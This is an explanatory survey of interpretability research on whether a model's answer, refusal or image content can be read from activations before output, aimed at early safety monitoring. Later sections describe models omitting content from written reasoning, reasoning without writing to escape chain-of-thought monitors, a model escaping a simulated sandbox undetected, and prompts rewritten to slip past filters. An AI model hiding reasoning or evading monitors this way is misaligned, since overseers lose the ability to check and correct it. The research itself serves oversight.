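Qwen settled on a letter about as firmly on the graduate-level questions as on easier ones, even though the letter was usually wrong. Its accuracy on the graduate-level questions rose only from 24% to 40%, but the average rank of its eventual choice went from 2.22 to 1.05.

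The near-chance accuracy before the jump might mean only that the plain logit lens cannot read those layers. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) instead used the tuned lens on a version of the same Llama model, with different questions. The probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, close to the hard decision layer at 18. In a larger Qwen model, the rise came between layers 22 and 25. The abrupt change therefore does not depend on the choice of lens.

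Neither lens shows whether the model had already chosen an answer in some other form. For a question about which animal barks, it might represent "dog" at layer 12 and convert that into "C" at layer 18. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they tracked only the labels and would have missed other ways of representing an option. Their results with Roman numerals suggest that the choice of labels matters. From layer 25 on, Qwen averaged 57% with Roman numerals and 70% with letters, but at the last layer it reached 77% with Roman numerals and 72% with letters. The model answered the questions at least as well with Roman numerals, but it took more layers to express its answers that way.

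The researchers also tested Qwen on math word problems, which it answered in its own words. At the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th token of the answer, the top candidate again stabilized at around layer 25, but the pattern was weaker. They treat this result as preliminary.

### Changing the form without the content

A patching experiment that tests whether form comes before content needs prompts that differ in both, so that researchers can tell which one the patch transferred. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used translation prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers pasted the activations at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200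 such pairs.

| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Activations pasted in the middle range already carried the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book, so the later layers took "lemon" from the second prompt and expressed it in Italian. If the model had settled the concept before the language, pasting in this range would have produced "book" in Chinese.

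The order varies by task. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched activations between languages as models completed statements such as "The capital of France is". In the two models with the same general design as current chatbots, the last token first encoded what the statement required, such as a capital, then the output language, and finally the answer. Models therefore settled the language first in translation but not in recalling facts. In both tasks, though, they settled what sort of answer to give before the answer itself.

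The result on facts comes closest of these to a gist-first order. A request for a capital implies that the answer is a city, and "Paris" is the detail. But the user's question already specifies a capital, so a monitor gains little by detecting this inside the network instead of reading the question. The translation experiment shows that form can come before content, but this is not the same as broad before narrow, because Italian and Chinese are not broader categories that contain "book" and "lemon".

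A version of the same experiment could test whether the model settles the broad category first. One prompt would ask for a dog whose name begins with T (terrier), and another for a bird whose name begins with S (sparrow). The researcher would paste activations from the dog prompt into the bird prompt. If the model settles the kind of animal before the letter, pasting at some range of layers should produce a dog beginning with S, such as a spaniel. If it settles the letter first, the result should be a bird beginning with T, such as a thrush. The researcher would need to repeat this with other clues, since initial letters may simply be harder for the model to work out than kinds of animal.

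*The Grounding Gap* (2026) hints that a feature's breadth affects when it appears. It used sparse autoencoders to count the features in Gemma-3-4B that were active before various nouns. Features that responded to several nouns from one category became slightly more common after layer 15 and then held steady until the last layer. The count of all noun-related features, most of them more specific, grew from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. The paper hypothesizes that the category features handle the general theme. However, there are far more nouns than categories, so the number of specific features could keep growing even if the model settled the category and the noun at the same time.

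### From a negative tone to "I'm sorry"

The result that sounds most useful for oversight is about tone. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave chat models harmful and harmless requests and used the logit lens to read the position where the reply would begin. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the early layers gave meaningless tokens. Between about layers 16 and 24, the words had a positive tone for harmless requests and a negative tone for harmful ones. Later layers turned these into the opening words of an answer or a refusal.

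Base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants, did not show this tone. Their middle layers gave words such as "answer" for both kinds of request, though classifiers could distinguish the two kinds from the activations. The researchers conclude that the model can already make this distinction before it is trained as an assistant, and that the training links it to a positive or negative start.

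They also measured how consistent the middle layers were across harmful requests. They took the five words that appeared most often among the top five candidates and averaged the share of requests in which each appeared. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.66 and never complied with the harmful requests, while Vicuna-7B scored 0.25 and complied with 11% of them. Across seven models, the correlation between consistency and compliance was −0.52. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

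It is also unclear whether tone is a separate stage. "Unfortunately" is negative in tone, but it is also a common way to begin a refusal. Its appearance at layer 18 could mean that the model represents a general negative tone before any specific wording, or only that one possible opening word has started to move up the ranking of candidate words.

Later work has found that the exact words of a refusal do come late. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B that began "I'm sorry, but I". Even after the model had written "I'm", the word "sorry" first became the top-ranked next word at block 22 or 23 of 28 in every case. The paper warns that this doesn't identify the point where the model decides to refuse. A word's probability can rise for many layers before the word ranks first. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the options from their questions, the first word of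 a refusal became gradually more likely from about layer 11.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar progression in the features of Gemma-2-9B. The features it examined at layer 9 responded to things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 responded to apologies and safety warnings. Removing a group of features at layer 31 reduced the share of harmful requests that the model formally refused from 100% to 75%, so the model was using them. However, the early features describe the request, not the reply the model is about to give.

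An early negative tone does not guarantee a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied a 19-layer model that reasons in writing before it answers. During its reasoning, the logit lens showed words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9. But the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was largest in the last layers and almost unrelated to the signal that marked a request as harmful. When the researchers strengthened that signal at layer 10 for a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect was gone by the output. When they strengthened it at every token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. In this model, the refusal took shape over many tokens.

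Models also differ in how they arrive at a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that in some the decision was fixed early, while in others it could still be reversed. Zhou and colleagues' finding about layers 16 to 24 therefore applies to particular older models and is not a general rule.

The link between the opening words and the outcome is even weaker in reasoning models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without written reasoning must decide before its first token whether to refuse, whereas a reasoning model can decide as it writes. They found that fixing the written reasoning made the outcome much more predictable.

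Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that two reasoning models began most replies to harmful requests with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. In the last layers, these words rose to the top of the candidates for the next word and refusal words fell, whether or not the model eventually refused. A monitor that treated a positive opening as a sign of compliance would have misclassified every refusal that began this way.

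The first word of the reasoning can influence the outcome even when it doesn't reliably predict it. When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with "Safety", the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers fell from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in the other.

### Form and tone are not the topic

Suppose a user asks which nearby office would be easiest to enter at night. Before the model writes its first token, its middle layers may show that the reply will be in English and, in some models, that it will probably open with an apology. A refusal to write malware could also be in English and open with an apology. The content comes later, and a model that complies might begin with "The" and not choose a building until twenty tokens after that.

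The evidence on next words therefore suggests that an answer's form, and sometimes its tone, can be read early, but it doesn't show the same for content. It doesn't rule out reading the topic early either. When the next token is "The", a lens may show the same candidates for a break-in and a cake recipe, but the activations could still hold information about later words that a probe might recover.

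## Reading where an answer is heading before it is written

Predicting the rest of an answer could give an overseer far more time to react than predicting the next word. This can work only if the model's activations at the start of the answer, or during the reasoning before it, contain information about text the model has not yet written.

### Plans and forecasts

Information about where an answer is heading can be a plan or a forecast. A plan is a representation of something the model will write later that also shapes the words leading up to it. A forecast only predicts what the model will write. For example, if a user asks for a sonnet, a probe can detect the word "sonnet" and predict fourteen lines, even if nothing in the network represents the number of lines.

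A probe's accuracy can't distinguish the two. Before the model writes its first token, its activations depend entirely on the prompt, so anyone with a copy of the model could work out from the prompt whatever the probe reads. This also limits how accurate a forecast can be, because chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness and the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose a user asks which building to break into, and the model names the bank in 60% of its answers and the warehouse in the other 40%. The activations before the first token are the same every time, so no probe reading them can predict the answer correctly more than 60% of the time.

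A classifier that reads only the prompt's text is a useful control. If it predicts the answer as well as the probe does, an overseer gains nothing by reading activations. If the probe does better, the model has computed something that the classifier missed, but may not use it.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it has a plan. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a representation as a plan only if it causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In some models, the researchers found features that represented "accountant" and caused the model to write "an", and removing these features changed the output.

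### A rhyme chosen before its line

The best-known evidence of planning comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They approximated the network with a more interpretable one and traced how its features influenced each other. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line, so the model had begun selecting a rhyme before it wrote the line.

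The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green", which they had found in a different poem. This changed the last word of the line, but only when they intervened at the line break rather than at other tokens.

The intervention also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". Adding the feature for "green" changed this line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and adding the one for "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. The representation therefore influenced both the planned word and the words before it, as the strict definition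 requires.

This conflicts with a gist-first order, because a specific word was available before the general wording of the line. If a model planned a break-in the same way, it might choose the bank first and build the rest of the plan around it. A monitor waiting for a general description of the plan would then get no warning before the model had chosen the bank.

The result still partly fits a gist-first order, though. At the line break, features for the rhyming sound activated features for particular words, so the group of rhyming words seems to have come before any specific word. The model also had at least two candidate words at that point. In one poem, adding the "rabbit" feature produced a line that ended in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the exact word.

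Rhyme is also a special case, because the last word of a line restricts the words before it far more than in ordinary prose. Even in poems, the researchers found features for planned words only about half the time, although their method may have missed some.

Other models often hold the same information without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. The probe therefore predicted the rhyme in the other models without showing that they had planned it.

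*What's the plan?* (2026) seems to disagree. It reports that steering activations can change the rhyme in many models. Steering also changed answers to questions, such as "whale". The two results are compatible if steering can push a model into planning it would not do by itself. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* supports this explanation. It found that models often identify a rhyme in advance but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead, and that steering them toward a planned word can bring out some planning.

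### Predicting the properties of a whole answer

A couplet gives only a few words of lead time. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether entire answers could be predicted in advance. They trained small nonlinear probes on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on their base versions, to predict six properties of an answer before the model wrote it.

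| Property of the coming answer | Task | Layers where probes did best |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an ordinary instruction | Middle |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a math problem | Middle |
| Which animal appears | Continue a story with a new animal | Late |
| Which option the model picks | Explain, then answer a multiple-choice question | Late |
| Whether the answer is correct | Answer a hard multiple-choice question | Similar in all but the first few |
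| Whether the model's stance fits the facts | Discuss a statement, then agree or express doubt | Similar in all but the first few |

The predicted lengths and numbers of steps closely followed the true ones for chat models, and less closely for base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing for both kinds of model. The probes also worked on a second dataset of the same type, such as a different collection of math problems, though less accurately. Within each model family, predictions were better for larger models.

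These results show that much about an answer can be predicted before it is written, but they do not show that the model has planned it. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, not with a classifier that reads the prompt. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may have detected only that the question is hard. Similarly, a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a duck than a parrot, and a classifier could predict that from the text alone. The researchers do not settle whether the representations influence what the model writes.

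Prediction was also easier than "before the first token" implies. To get more examples, the researchers cut some answers off several tokens before the crucial word and took readings there, when the model had already written much of the story. This probably raised the overall scores, but accuracy was already high at the start of the answer when they measured it at successive points.

Accuracy then fell in the middle of the answer and rose again toward the end. Dong and colleagues tested this for the choice of animal and for correctness. They suggest that the model starts with an overview, turns to local wording and later returns to the overview. The information may also have stayed in the activations but in a different format, like the signals in the monkeys' face cells. Either way, a probe that works well at the start of an answer may be less reliable halfway through.

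The table doesn't establish that broad properties become readable before specific ones. The choice of animal was most readable in late layers and correctness was readable in early ones, but the tasks weren't equally difficult, because correctness has two possible values while the animal task had four options and the multiple-choice task had five. Length and correctness also aren't the gist of a story about a duck. To test the order, researchers could ask for stories about birds and mammals and compare how early they can read the animal's class and its species.

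Some of the clearest evidence concerns response length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found that even a simple linear probe can estimate how much of a response remains. Models seem unable to report this themselves. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their answers, chat models' estimates were far worse than the probe's, and base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the true length. An overseer therefore can't replace the probe by asking the model how long its answer will be.

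### Predicting an unsafe answer from the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, which gives an overseer time to act. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether the chain of thought can also be used to predict if the answer will be safe.

The study used five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Training on math and science problems had weakened these models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. The test requests came from three standard sets: StrongReject (313 requests), SORRY-Bench (450) and HarmBench (200). Every request was harmful, so the task was to predict which ones the model would answer, not which ones were harmful. A response counted as safe if the model refused.

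The researchers had each model produce its full reasoning, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and generated a new answer to see what the model would have said at that point. An automatic judge labelled each answer. The researchers compressed the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence to 50 numbers, which the linear probe then read.

They compared the probe with several monitors that read only text, including language models such as GPT-4.1. Another monitor was ModernBERT, a smaller language model trained on the same kind of labelled examples as the probe. The classifiers that came with the test sets checked whether the reasoning itself was harmful. The comparison also included seven graduate students who worked with language models.

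The main measure was the F1 score, which combines how many of the predicted refusals were real with how many of the real refusals the monitor found:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{correctly predicted refusals}}{\text{predicted refusals} + \text{actual refusals}}$$

The table gives the scores for the smallest s1.1 model, which has 7 billion parameters, after about 500 tokens of reasoning.

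| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the right rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| ModernBERT | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Harmfulness classifier | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |

ModernBERT is the fairest comparison because it also learned to predict this model's answers. GPT-4.1-nano had no examples to learn from, and the harmfulness classifiers detect harmful text, which is a different task. A model can discuss a crime in detail in its reasoning and then refuse, or it can reason that it should refuse and then comply. In one case, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway.

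The comparison with people used 100 training examples and 60 test cases. The students did worse than the probe, and those who had studied the training examples did worse than those who had not. They said they had relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. One estimated that studying the examples properly would have taken 20 hours. The full GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe, even with the same 100 examples in its prompt.

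It is hard to tell from an F1 score of about 70 how many unsafe answers a probe would miss. Suppose a model refuses 25 of 100 harmful requests. A probe that predicts 30 refusals and gets 19 right scores 69, but it lets through 11 of the 75 unsafe answers. A second probe that predicts 18 refusals and gets 15 right scores 70 and lets through only 3 unsafe answers, but it also flags 10 of the 25 refusals. An operator would need to know which of these the actual probe resembles.

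The probe's advantage also depends on the measure. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all thresholds rather than at a single one. This table compares the probe with the best text-based monitor for each model on StrongReject.

| Model | Best text monitor, F1 | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, area | Probe, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7 billion | 52 | 69 | 59 | 73 |
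| s1.1, 14 billion | 47 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| s1.1, 32 billion | 67 | 75 | 77 | 83 |
| R1-Qwen, 7 billion | 44 | 56 | 53 | 53 |
| R1-Llama, 8 billion | 52 | 58 | 61 | 54 |

The probe had the higher F1 score for all five models. On the area measure, it scored clearly higher for two models, roughly the same for two and lower for one. The claim that activations are more informative than text is therefore well supported for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter s1.1 models but less certain for the others.

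### How early the probe works

The score rose almost linearly with the share of the reasoning the model had completed, from about 50 before the first sentence to between 75 and 80 at the end, which puts the halfway score at roughly 63 to 65. The pattern was almost the same whether the model had 500 or 4,000 tokens to reason with. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning.

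The probe scored 50 before the model had reasoned at all, well above the 27 that guessing gives on the same requests. This early gain is nearly half of the probe's eventual improvement over guessing. It may come from predicting the outcome based on the kind of request, since a model refuses some kinds more often than others. A text classifier given only the request would show how much of the gain a monitor could get without reading activations.

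The distance to the answer also mattered. With 4,000 tokens available, probes predicting an answer 50 sentences ahead scored about 50 to 60 when given 30 to 40 sentences, and 35 to 40 when given five or fewer. Surprisingly, probes trained only to predict the answer that would follow immediately did better at long range than probes trained for that task. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's response may be largely determined early on.

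If a model reasons for 4,000 tokens before answering, an alarm halfway through leaves about 2,000 tokens in which to act before the answer starts. Detectors that read the first words of a response can act only once the answer has begun. Even a prediction at the end of the reasoning is early enough to block the whole answer. But the reasoning itself may contain harmful instructions, so an overseer has less time if users can see it.

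The probe worked with as few as 50 training examples, but it was tested only on models whose reasoning training had damaged their safety, and only on refusal. The test sets contained no ordinary requests, such as one for a cake recipe, so the results do not show how often the probe would wrongly flag them. The probe also predicts only whether the model will comply, so the results do not show that the kind of harm in an answer can be read before details such as the specific building.

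### When the answer stops changing

An early prediction is only useful if the model doesn't reverse course afterwards. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the answer would be correct if the model had to stop now, and the other is whether the final answer will be correct. The paper writes the first probability as π and the second as Φ. The expected change in π over the next step is the drift, b. When the reasoning ends at step τ, the current answer becomes the final one, so the two probabilities must meet:

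$$\Phi_t = \pi_t + \mathbb{E}\left[\,b_t + b_{t+1} + \dots + b_{\tau-1} \mid \text{text so far}\,\right]$$

The same equation works with "unsafe" in place of "correct". Suppose a model is a quarter of the way through its reasoning and would give an unsafe answer 30% of the time if it stopped there. If further reasoning is expected to add 40 percentage points, the final answer will be unsafe 70% of the time. An overseer who interrupts the model to check its current answer would measure the 30% rate and underestimate the risk of an unsafe final answer.

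Chan and colleagues' two kinds of probe correspond roughly to these two quantities. The probes trained on the immediate answer also predicted later answers fairly well, which suggests that many outcomes stayed the same. But the scores of 50 to 60 at long range are low enough that outcomes may still have reversed often.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of each answer at the end of every reasoning step, using questions with a known solution. Typically, the model's preferred answer kept changing until a sharp transition, after which one answer stayed at high probability and the remaining steps had no effect on it. The transition often took a single step and came well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

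They also trained probes to recognize from activations whether the model had passed this point, and the probes worked on kinds of tasks absent from their training data. Before the model finishes, such a probe could estimate whether the answer is stable, and a monitor could combine this probe with another that predicts whether the answer will be unsafe.

The point at which a model commits to an answer varies a lot, however. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) took multiple-choice picture questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong and ranked the options after each quarter of the reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option ranked first by the halfway mark and stayed there, while in the rest the model settled on its wrong answer later. Those figures cover only mistakes, but they agree with Dalton's finding that few correct answers to sums were stable by halfway. Always reading the probe at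 the halfway mark would therefore be too early for many answers.

At the other extreme, a model may have an answer before it starts to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the written reasoning with dots and checked whether the answer changed. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B, which changed 52% of its answers to questions about sports. *What's the plan?* cites evidence from models that researchers had biased toward a wrong answer. The models often wrote reasoning that justified the wrong answer, so they must have represented that answer before they wrote the reasoning.

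A model that has an answer before it starts writing can still change it. When *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* substituted incorrect reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about anachronisms, even though reasoning had contributed least to accuracy on that task. An early probe can therefore identify the current answer correctly and still be wrong about the final one, especially if a user, web page or tool adds new text to the conversation.

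Unfinished answers can distort measurements of reversals. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studied a model that recommended walking to a car wash, without working out how the car would get there. In the first run, written reasoning seemed to help, and the model committed to the wrong answer in 45 to 95% of cases, depending on the condition. But 35 outputs gave no answer, 31 of them because they hit the limit of 1,024 tokens in the middle of the reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, none of the 210 outputs ran out of space, and the error rate rose to between 85 and 100%. The apparent benefit came from counting interrupted outputs as if the model had avoided the mistake.

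### Reasoning that never appears in the text

All of these methods follow reasoning as the model writes it. Recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing anything. When they do, an answer may take shape within a few forward passes instead of over thousands of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute describes this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected.

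One test used math problems that models had to solve without writing down any working, so a monitor reading the text would have seen only the question and the answer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For the earlier models in the test, the limit was about 6 minutes.

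Models have also become better at leaving things out of their written reasoning. When AISI told models to omit particular content, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models omit things in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that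 required the most complicated actions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated where these abilities come from. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could give it more control over what its written reasoning contained, and so could training on text from other models. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

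A probe does not need the reasoning to appear in words, so it could keep working where a text monitor fails. But Chan and colleagues tested theirs only on models that wrote out their reasoning, and it needed about half of that text to become reliable. If a model settles its answer before it writes the first sentence, the probe has to work from the prompt's activations, where it scored about 50.

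## Stopping unsafe images while they are forming

An image generator produces an unfinished picture after every denoising step, so a monitor can inspect the picture while it forms. Coarse features tend to emerge before fine ones. This order comes largely from how noise hides detail, regardless of what a particular network has learned, so image generators come closer than language models to settling the gist first by design. But "coarse" here means blurry, not broad in category.

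### Why coarse detail emerges first

A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with random noise. If x₀ is a clean picture and ε is the noise, the mixture at time t is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The signal share ᾱ falls from 1 for a clean picture to almost 0 for pure noise. The network learns to predict the noise in a mixture of picture and noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, so the signal share rises towards 1 and time t runs backwards. Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

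Pictures have much more power at low spatial frequencies, which survive blurring, than at high ones. According to *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), this is why added noise affects high frequencies first, while low ones persist for longer. Suppose a picture's power falls as 1/f² with frequency f, the noise has the same power at every frequency, and the two are equal at f = 1. In the mixture, the picture's power at frequency f is ᾱ/f² and the noise's power is 1 − ᾱ. The picture stands out when

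$$\frac{\bar\alpha}{f^2} > 1-\bar\alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \bar\alpha > \frac{f^2}{1+f^2}$$

A feature with frequency f emerges only when the signal share exceeds 0.5 for f = 1, 0.94 for f = 4 and 0.996 for f = 16. If a person's outline has a frequency of about 1 and the blade in their hand a frequency of about 16, the outline emerges when the signal share is about half, but the blade emerges only when the noise is almost gone.

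People can sort heavily blurred pictures into animals and cars, so a monitor might recognize some broad categories when only an image's coarse structure has formed. But if only the blade makes a picture harmful, the harm is harder to detect early because fine details form later. The calculation is only a guide, because a network can combine weak evidence from many pixels and a latent may not follow the same power law as a picture.

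### When the class becomes fixed

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, made a similar comparison of signal and noise for whole categories. They considered sets of pictures from two very different classes, such as pandas and seashores, and assumed that the direction in which the pictures varied most was the one that separated the classes. If the variance in that direction is Λ, the class becomes fixed around the time t_S when

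$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1$$

The signal share is e^(−2t) in their notation, so the class becomes fixed at a share of about 1/Λ. For 32-pixel-wide pictures of pandas and seashores, Λ was 12.1, which gives a share of about 8%. For larger pictures from the LSUN collection, Λ was 60.5, which gives less than 2%.

To test the prediction, the researchers stopped a generator partway, copied the unfinished picture and completed the two copies with different random noise. The two finished pictures belonged to the same class about half the time when the copy was made early, as expected by chance, and almost always when it was made late. The change happened near the predicted time in all five sets of pictures.

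They also found a later point at which a generator trained on few pictures commits to reproducing one of them. It settles on "panda" first and on a particular panda afterwards, which is a fully gist-first order. However, they had to train on as few as 200 pictures to study the second stage, which is memorization that developers try to avoid.

On this theory, a distinction becomes fixed early only if it accounts for a lot of the variation between pictures. Pictures of pandas and seashores differ in almost every pixel, but a picture of a cook holding a knife over an onion may differ much less from one of an attacker holding a knife over a person. If the variance between harmful and harmless pictures were 1 instead of 60, the outcome could remain undecided until the signal share reached about half.

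In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) found that some details can form before the class does. They added noise to ImageNet photographs up to a chosen time, then had a generator remove it. With little noise, a leopard came back as a leopard with slightly different eyes. At about half the maximum time, the class suddenly changed. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. With other amounts of noise, the same leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

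They measured this on 10,000 pictures by comparing an image classifier's activations before and after. Similarity at the output dropped sharply around the halfway point, while similarity in the early layers, which respond to simple features, declined gradually. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar. So during generation, a picture's black spots may already be forming while it could still become either a leopard or a butterfly. This is consistent with the frequency calculation, because simple features such as a colour or a large dark patch can have a low frequency.

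Their explanation treats a picture as a tree. The class expands into two parts, each part into two smaller ones, and so on for ten levels, down to 1,024 small features. Each part is one of 32 kinds, and each kind can expand into eight different pairs, so only 256 of the 1,024 conceivable pairs ever occur. An ideal denoiser can use this to correct errors, because one half of a pair narrows down the other. If it assigns probability p to the correct value of each part at one level, the probability one level up is approximately

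$$p' = \frac{p^2 + 0.007\,(1-p^2)}{p^2 + 0.25\,(1-p^2)}$$

Starting from p = 0.35 for the small features and applying the formula ten times gives 0.97 for the class. Starting from 0.25 gives 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. A small increase in noise can therefore make the class unrecoverable, even though each small feature can still be recovered far more often than by guessing.

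*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which the class changed at 60 to 70% of the maximum time, rather than at the halfway point. If a 50-step generator spaced its steps evenly, the class would become fixed somewhere between steps 15 and 25. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same stages in models that denoise discrete symbols instead of pixels, so the stages may also occur in language models that work by denoising.

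A prompt changes when the image's class becomes fixed. Sclocchi and colleagues used a generator without a prompt, but a user who types "panda" has largely chosen the class before the first step. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses generators of two linked kinds of data and shows that the strength of the link affects when the class becomes fixed. A detector that works very early may therefore be responding to the prompt rather than the picture.

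### Reading the predicted noise

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, built a detector called In-Generation Detection. It uses a small classifier to check the noise that the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50, and stops generation if the classifier labels that noise unsafe. They trained the classifier on 1,400 harmful prompts from I2P, a collection covering seven categories such as violence and self-harm, and 1,400 harmless captions from COCO, a collection of described photographs.

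The detector was right 91% of the time on new prompts from the same two collections. In a second test, the researchers used automatic attacks to rewrite sexual prompts to get past text filters, and the detector was right 94% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 92.45% is the average of the two tests. The researchers also tried other steps on the ordinary prompts.

| Step | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones |
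|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% |
| 25 | 84% | 42% |
| 35 | 88% | 30% |
| 50 | 90% | 21% |

Seven text filters averaged 53 to 65% accuracy across the two tests, but much of the gap between them and In-Generation Detection came from the filters' thresholds. On AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the best two filters scored 0.91 and 0.92, compared with 0.97 for In-Generation Detection. On openly toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan, a filter called Detoxify was 99.7% accurate and In-Generation Detection was 89.7% accurate.

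### The prompt or the picture?

The predicted noise depends on the prompt from the first step. In most text-to-image generators the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon(x_t) + \gamma\,\big[\varepsilon(x_t, \text{prompt}) - \varepsilon(x_t)\big]$$

The number γ sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. At step 5 the picture has barely begun to form, but the term in brackets already contains information about the prompt.

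The results by step suggest that the detector picks up the prompt's influence. It did best at step 5, lost ten percentage points by step 15 and then slowly recovered. If it were reading the emerging picture, it should do worst at the beginning and improve from there. One possible explanation is that it relies mainly on the prompt's influence at first, when that is easiest to read, and on the picture later.

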